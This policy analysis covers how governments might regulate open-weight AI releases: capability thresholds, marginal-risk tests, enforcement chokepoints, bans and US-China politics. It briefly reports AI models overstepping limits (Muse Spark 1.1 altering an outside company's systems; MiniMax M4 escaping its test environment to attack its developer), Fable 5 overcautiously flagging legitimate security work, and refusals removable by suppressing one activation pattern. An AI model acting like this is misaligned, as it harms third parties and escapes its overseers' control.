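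GLM-5.3 has also changed the baseline. A new open model that only matches it adds little risk under NTIA's definition, so the case for restricting that model is weaker than it was for GLM-5.3. The evidence on biology is less direct because most of it comes from closed models, and a regulator should not assume that one threshold suits both dangers.

### How small steps add up

OpenAI's researchers warned that a series of small steps could defeat a test of marginal risk. Suppose a regulator lets developers publish any model that completes at most five more tasks than the best open model. If that model completes 40 tasks, the next release could complete 45, the one after that 50, and the eighth 80. Every release would stay within the limit because each one raises the baseline for the next.

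Something similar happened last summer. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June, and later found Kimi K3 to be better. GLM-5.3 overtook both in August. In Z.ai's tests on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 raised the best open score by about 8 points, and GLM-5.3 raised it by another 22. A rule that allowed increases of up to 25 points per release would have permitted both models, even though together they raised the score by about 30 points in less than 11 weeks.

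Test scores can also understate an increase in capability. Suppose an attack has 32 stages, like AISI's simulation, and that the stages are independent and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each stage 95 per cent of the time completes the whole attack in 19 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per stage, it completes the attack in 52 per cent of attempts. An improvement of three percentage points per stage therefore nearly triples the success rate.

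One remedy is to fix the baseline, for example by comparing every release in a given year with the best open model on 1 January. Another is to set an absolute limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in ordinary risk management, people decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse it. Under a purely marginal test, nobody decides whether the existing level is acceptable.

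Tse and colleagues propose comparing open models with the best closed models instead. An open release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would need only light measures. This concentrates effort where surprises are most likely, but as with any threshold that moves with the best model, the requirements for a given model loosen as closed models improve. If the best closed models completed 95 of the 100 tasks, Model X would need only light measures. Tse and colleagues also warn that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm may follow.

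### What people lose without the weights

Stout wants to treat open weights as part of the defence. He argues that a $200 monthly subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas a free local model could check emails for phishing, read logs and examine suspicious machines. Closed models can also block legitimate security work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan the team's own software for security problems.

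Most of the tasks Stout lists do not need a model that can break into networks, so a high enough threshold would not restrict them. Defenders who need to imitate a skilled attacker are harder to help. Vetted access is one answer, and Fasano and colleagues report that the partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software without anyone publishing the weights. But a small company that nobody has vetted, or that needs help in the middle of the night, gets nothing from such a programme.

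Safety research is another good reason to release weights openly. Thinking Machines point out that scientists know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. They learned, for instance, that suppressing a single pattern in a model's internal activity can remove its refusals. Much of this work can use models below the threshold, and developers could give vetted researchers access to models above it. But researchers would then need a company's permission to look for faults in its product, which is an uncomfortable arrangement if the company can refuse.

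Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor (2026)*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Just Security argues that outside oversight of the companies could also prevent this. In principle it could, but an overseer can lose its independence or its budget, and people who hold the weights do not rely on an overseer.

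This objection is stronger the more models the threshold covers. A rule that covered one unusually dangerous model would hardly concentrate power. But general ability and hacking ability have tended to rise together, so a fixed threshold could eventually cover every leading model and leave the public with weaker ones.

A stricter threshold for open release would also make customers depend more on API providers for the strongest models, and a government can cut off that access, as happened for 18 days in June. A hospital could keep a weaker open model as a fallback, which would be enough for summarising records but perhaps not for the work it bought the stronger model to do. A government that wants developers to withhold weights therefore ought to limit its own power to cut off API access, or users will have good reason to oppose the rule.

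### Three policies for Model X

Suppose the same developer also has Model Y, which completes 45 of the 100 tasks without refusals. The table shows which releases would need review under each policy.

| Policy | Model X through an API | Model X for download | Model Y for download |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 50 | Review | Review | No review |
| 50 for an API, 40 for download | Review | Review | Review |
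| 50 for an API, exemption for download | Review | No review | No review |

MacCarthy makes the best case for applying one threshold to open release and API access, arguing that the reasons for supervising safety controls on closed models also apply to open ones. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of that model's successor. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the successor from the same tests because of that plan. A single threshold is also easy to explain and gives developers no reason to choose one form of release over the other.

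A single threshold can still lead to different decisions for the two versions of a model if officials review what the public could do with each. Model X completes four tasks through the API and 52 as a download, so officials could approve API access and refuse open release. The law would not need to specify that downloads are worse. The weakness of this approach is that Model Y would not be reviewed at all.

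The case for a lower threshold for open release is that capability estimates can be wrong. Model Y's score is as uncertain as Model X's, so its true success rate could plausibly be 55 per cent. Better tools or further fine-tuning might raise it further, and the developer could respond effectively only if it had kept the weights. A developer with the same tolerance for harm in both cases could therefore set the threshold at 40 for downloads and 50 for APIs, leaving a margin for mistakes that nobody can correct after release.

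The review would burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless, as Model Y did, and small developers who cannot afford a long review. The 40-task threshold would also become outdated once a foreign developer had published a model that completes 60 tasks, because reviewing every domestic release above 40 would then achieve very little.

The best argument for exempting open release is that the government should supervise whoever can prevent misuse most easily. Stout thinks this is usually the company that provides access, because it sees accounts, payments and patterns of use that the publisher of a file can't. An exemption also keeps American developers in a market where Chinese models are free to download, and it avoids a constitutional fight over publication.

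But the publisher does control the decision to release, which is the last point at which anyone can keep the ability scarce. An exemption also rewards the wrong choice, because the developer of Model X could escape a review of its guarded API by giving everybody the unguarded weights. The exemption is hard to defend when the best open model completes only 40 tasks, though it would make sense if several open models already completed 51, because a review of Model X would then protect hardly anyone.

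A regulator can use both a threshold and a marginal-risk test. The threshold determines which models officials examine, and the marginal-risk test helps them decide what to do with each one. Under a lower threshold for release, Model Y's developer might wait a few weeks and then publish, because the model completes only five more tasks than what is already available. Officials would have to record each such approval and add up the increases in capability.

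### Positions and interests in the 2026 debate

Few of the main participants openly want a general ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported in July that both companies oppose one, although their chief executives disagree about how cautious to be. In the article attacking the exemption, MacCarthy also calls a ban "a terrible idea."

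The July letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". It argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a handful of them would be single points of failure. These are good reasons not to rely on closed models alone. But the letter does not say what should happen to an open model that fails a serious safety test, and a rule that waited for demonstrated harm would come too late to prevent the release of the model that caused it.

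R Street also opposes restrictions. It prefers voluntary federal guidelines and investment in checking where models come from and whether anyone has tampered with them. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 helped attackers, but he still wants American laboratories to publish more weights. If attackers already have a good open model, he wants defenders to have good ones of every kind.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would reduce dependence on Chinese models while keeping the evaluation requirement. The schedule is the risky part, because evaluators would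 face pressure to approve releases that customers already expected.

In *Can open weight models ever be safe?*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, favours stricter conditions for more advanced systems and might reserve some weights for verified users. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that publishes its weights, accept that open release may need a lower threshold.

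Companies throughout this dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and many signatories of the letter host such models or build products on them. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the 25 original signatories. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The later list includes OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic.

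Companies that sell API access have the opposite interest. Patience (2026) observes in *Edition 15* that open models limit what those companies can charge, even without a large market share. Lawfare cites an unnamed source close to the administration who claims that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. If so, some of them take a different position in private than in public. A rule requiring the same independent tests of everyone would at least be harder for either side to use for commercial advantage than one relying on a developer's own results.

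danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, discloses that he works for a company that serves open models, and then argues that the urgent danger lies in the systems that leading laboratories use internally to speed up their own research. His employer would benefit if regulators looked elsewhere, but the gap he identifies is real. A threshold that applies only when a developer releases a model or opens an API does not touch one that it keeps for its own staff.

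## How a restriction on release could be enforced

A government that wants to keep a dangerous model off the open internet has to deal with only one company while the developer holds all the copies of the weights. Once the developer publishes them, the government has to deal with everyone who might store, serve or run the file.

### Action before release

Officials could demand advance notice, a test, a waiting period, access for vetted users only, or a licence to publish. US law already supports parts of this:

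| Measure | Existing US authority | What a new law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | California requires a report at release; the 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act | A federal duty to report some weeks before the upload |
| Mandatory test | None at federal level, since the June 2026 review is voluntary | Power for a body such as CAISI to demand the model and test altered versions |
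| Waiting period | None for weights | A fixed delay, starting when the developer hands over the model |
| Vetted access | Export licences and exemptions for named organisations, while the weights are unpublished | Criteria for who qualifies, including users inside the United States |
| Licence to publish | BIS could arguably create one by adding weights to its control list and writing another exception to the published exclusion | A threshold set by Congress, with deadlines and court review |

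The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. A president could use it to restore the reporting duties of 2023, but only while Congress keeps renewing the act's temporary powers. A developer who only had to give notice could still upload the weights without waiting for a reply, as under the old email rule for encryption source code.

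According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban on open weights but backed mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues would go further and let the test results determine how openly a developer may release a model. They found no commonly adopted standard for that decision, so Congress would have to set one or tell an agency to do it.

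For now, officials rely on pressure. *License to Model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the June review as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls. That threat is serious for a company that makes its money from an API, but weaker against one about to publish its weights, because the Export Administration Regulations no longer apply to weights once they are public.

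No US rule has yet required a licence to publish weights, and export law would be an awkward basis for such a rule. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. A statute on dangerous releases could treat domestic and foreign users alike, but it would need the First Amendment protections that Vagle recommends.

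The European Commission can restrict the supply of a systemic-risk model in the EU, but it does not license releases, so it would have to justify any order against a particular model.

Suppose the developer of Model X, the imaginary hacking model, plans to publish its weights on 1 March. Model X completes 52 of 100 tasks. The threshold is 50, and the best open model completes 40.

With 30 days' notice, officials would learn of the plan at the end of January. They could warn software companies and ask the developer to reconsider, but the upload would go ahead. Mandatory testing would give them independent scores, including one for a version fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. A bad result would serve only as a warning unless the law also let them delay or refuse the release.

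A waiting period would give defenders time to use Model X before attackers could, though a month would be too short for many hospitals. Meanwhile, the developer could give selected security teams access through its own servers. Sending them the weights would be riskier. If 50 organisations each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40 per cent.

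If releasing a model required a licence, officials could refuse one for Model X for as long as the refusal protected anybody. If in June another developer published a model that completed 51 tasks, officials would have little reason to keep refusing.

All five measures depend on the developer obeying, because a fine cannot recall weights that have been released. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model, and a company in a hurry to release might choose to pay it. A penalty based on turnover, like the EU's, would deter a large company better. But it would not stop an employee from leaking the weights, so a serious scheme would also need security requirements and personal liability.

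### Chokepoints after release

Khawam argued in September 2026 that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning places that many users have to pass through and that a government can reach. Khawam starts from the June directive against Anthropic, which took only one letter because every user of Fable 5 depended on Anthropic. People who download a model no longer depend on its developer, but they still need a site that hosts the file and machines that can run it.

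An order to Hugging Face would stop most casual downloads of a banned model. No US statute authorizes the government to have an American model removed from a website because of its abilities, so Congress would have to create that power. Officials would also have to act fast. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and the cloud company Hyperstack had the model running on its own machines on 28 July. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, which takes about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection and much less in a data centre. Once a few hundred people have it, they can pass it directly to each other.

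Altered copies are harder to find than exact ones. A website can recognise a banned file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so every fine-tuned or compressed version would pass the check. To catch these versions, Hugging Face would have to work out which model each upload was derived from or test what it could do. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* counts more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

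Some cloud providers sell ready-made access to an open model, so they know which model they are running and could be required to stop offering it, check their customers or keep records. Others rent out bare machines, and a customer can load any file onto them without the provider seeing what it is. A law could require these companies to identify anyone who rents many AI chips at once. Requiring them to know what the chips are doing would be harder, because they would have to inspect customers' data, which would drive away hospitals and banks.

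Stout prefers to concentrate enforcement on firms that sell access. This is sensible for ordinary customers, but an attacker who expects the provider to monitor them can rent bare machines instead.

Governments can also ban the use of a model. Agencies already decide what runs on their own systems, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a defence bill ordering the removal of DeepSeek from Pentagon systems. For private businesses, a 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries, including China. The department used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The order defines transactions to include installing and using a product, so it might cover a free download. But it rests on IEEPA, the emergency powers act, which exempts informational materials, and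 that exemption might protect someone who imports a weights file. The order would not apply to Model X, which is American.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3's file stores about 4.5 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot has already compressed it heavily. AMD ran one copy on eight of its MI355X chips, which together have 2.3 terabytes of memory, and about a third of that was left for the model's working memory. Hyperstack used 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips across four servers, at $64 an hour. Northflank, a company that helps customers deploy models, says Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many users.

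Running Kimi K3 continuously costs about $46,000 a month at Hyperstack's price. That excludes hobbyists, most schools and small clinics, unless they use somebody else's API. But an attacker who needs the model for one weekend would pay about $3,000. Hardware cost is therefore a greater obstacle to people who want a private model every day than to a ransomware gang with one target.

A patient user might manage with much cheaper equipment. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes keeping the weights in the ordinary memory of an old two-processor server, with some help from a graphics card. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 16 of its 896 expert sub-networks for each token. If nearly all the weights are in those sub-networks, the server has to read about 28 gigabytes per token. Its memory can deliver at most about 400 gigabytes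 a second, which limits it to roughly 14 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent would need more than a week to write 10 million tokens. This is too slow for most businesses but not for someone with plenty of time, and no control on AI chips would affect the old server.

Training a large model takes far more hardware than running one. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, which was unusually cheap for its ability. Purchases and rentals on that scale are easier to notice, so chip controls can delay the next dangerous model even though they do little about models already online. The November 2026 rule on remote computing takes this approach, and Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it covers third-party data centres abroad. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee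 on the CCP welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had used for years.

Chip controls are a blunt way to enforce a capability threshold, because they slow the development of translation models as much as that of hacking models. Just Security accepts that the controls impose costs and delays on China, but notes that Chinese companies have kept releasing more capable models.

### What a ban would have to cover

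Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether it could be implemented and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, which is a country's ability to run its digital services without depending on a foreign power. The first two questions have no single answer, because a ban could prohibit several different acts:

| Prohibited act | Whom the US could reach | Main gap |
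|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | American developers | Foreign developers and anonymous leaks |
| Hosting the file | Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites | Foreign sites, direct sharing and altered copies |
| Selling access to the model | American hosts and clouds | Hosts abroad |
| Using the model at work | Government agencies and most companies | People already breaking the law |
| Possessing a copy | In theory, anyone in the country | Enforcement would mean searching private disks |

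A ban on publishing is the most useful kind of ban for Model X, since it applies while the developer has the only copies. Bans on hosting the model and selling access to it are also feasible, and would make a published model much less convenient to use. A ban on possession would be the most intrusive and would affect few attackers. It would also create legal risk for researchers who keep old models to study them.

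The effect on sovereignty depends on whose servers the ban covers. A ministry in Brazil and a start-up in Kenya both download models from American websites, so an order to those sites would cut them off without their governments having any say. The ministry and the start-up could turn to Chinese sites instead. Just Security similarly predicts that restricting American releases would redirect the spread of open AI towards Chinese models.

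### Whether only the law-abiding would comply

MacCarthy thinks safety reviews must be backed by a ban, so that developers cannot release a model that fails. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights.

MacCarthy compares the objection that some people would evade a ban to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns and many other things despite imperfect compliance. He adds that most people would have to get a dangerous model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. A banned model would survive on the dark web, where ordinary users would rarely go.

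He is right that imperfect enforcement does not make a ban useless. But guns are a poor comparison, because a smuggler has to obtain each one, whereas a single copy of a model can supply everyone. His comparison with child pornography is closer, since that also involves files that platforms can remove. But removing one copy of an image does some good by itself, while removing one copy of Model X does little if a capable attacker keeps another.

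How much a ban helps depends on who would cause the damage. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse Model X if it were easy to download, and a ban deters 900 of them. If all 1,000 would have done similar damage, the ban prevents 90 per cent of it. If the remaining 100 include the only people able to shut down a hospital, the ban prevents much less.

A ban on using restricted models would also hinder defenders. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems by using GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would normally have taken days. A company that obeyed a ban would lose that option, while its attacker could still use the model. Any ban on use would need an exception for security teams, which officials would have to approve before an emergency.

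MacCarthy concedes that the serious gap in enforcement is abroad, where foreign developers, cloud providers and customers are outside US jurisdiction. A ban imposed only by the US would be most effective for a model that only an American company could build, and would achieve little against one that a Chinese company had already published.

### The US debate over Chinese models

By mid-June 2026, a US interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

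Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the next month. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists the options then reportedly under discussion: trade blacklists, security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models. On 23 July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren thought some listings seemed certain.

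Industry objected within a day. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose a ban and share the letter defending open weights. Michele Catasta of the software company Replit, which signed the letter, told the magazine that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warned that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. It compared a ban to the US tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars.

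Even if Moonshot had been put on the Entity List, Americans could still have downloaded Kimi K3's weights, because the list restricts what people may send *to* a company. The designation would have made it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, and cautious businesses might have avoided its models.

Distillation is also a weak reason to restrict a model for safety. A rule against distilled models would depend on how a model was made, so it would restrict harmless distilled models and miss dangerous ones trained independently. Uren reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. The July industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asked for targeted legal and commercial rules against anyone who unlawfully extracts value from closed models.

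The government has so far done less about the models than officials threatened in July. The August review framework left out open models, at least American ones, which MacCarthy credits partly to the campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The November rule restricted Chinese companies' access to chips, which may slow Moonshot's next model, but American companies can keep using Kimi K3.

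A separate worry is that customers will become dependent on Chinese technology. Sharma compares Chinese open models to Huawei's telecoms business, arguing that China gives away the weights and sells the technology around them. If dependence is the danger, a capability threshold is the wrong tool, because customers can come to depend on a model that is poor at hacking.

### China's own controls

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "open source and openness" at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) disputes some observers' conclusion that Beijing had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks. He points out that Xi's next theme was security and controllability, and that China's main regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal emphasis. He thinks officials want both and have not decided how to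 balance them.

Officials were already discussing limits when Xi spoke. From June, the Ministry of Commerce led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Fortune's *China mulls limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the talks covered both open and closed models, as well as restrictions on who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that participants discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China (Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*).

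On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exclude access through an API. Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek, so the change was in the oversight of transfers.

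The Chinese proposal regulates the transfer of a model, which cannot be undone, and leaves API access alone. The United States did the reverse in June, when the government cut off foreign API access to two models while published weights stayed outside its export rules. The proposal also gives Chinese officials a formal point at which they could stop an open release, which American officials lack. Its purpose is to keep valuable technology under Beijing's control, which differs from the purpose of a safety threshold because a model can be commercially valuable without being dangerous.

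Chinese developers have started to restrict their own releases. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes MiniMax's M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. MiniMax said that M4 had broken published encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness, and could chain software flaws together to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems. The company restricted some abilities in the public release and planned to offer them separately to a few Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek published a policy in December with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

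Whether MiniMax's restriction lasts depends on how it works. If the company trained a finished model to hide the dangerous abilities, outsiders may be able to restore them by fine-tuning. If it kept a more capable version on its own servers, the restriction could hold until somebody stole that version or built one as capable. Foreign defenders get no access to the withheld abilities in either case.

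Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to end open releases, because identity checks and surveillance already cover the platforms where people could organise. He thinks a cyberattack, or proof that a model could help make a biological weapon, is more likely to change officials' minds. Chinese open models are about six months behind the best American ones, so officials may expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, giving Beijing time to block a release. Relying on that delay is reasonable for dangers that appear in testing, but riskier if the first clear evidence is an attack with a Chinese model that is already online.

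Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Webster thinks this is why Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Alibaba returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8, but followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue from outside companies that host the model.

These payments could matter to an international agreement. MacCarthy wants the United States to make compliance with its safety rules a condition of market access for every model, open or closed, and to use that condition as leverage in talks with China. A developer that earns money from American hosts could lose that income if it refused, so it would have much more reason to comply than one that releases its weights without payment.
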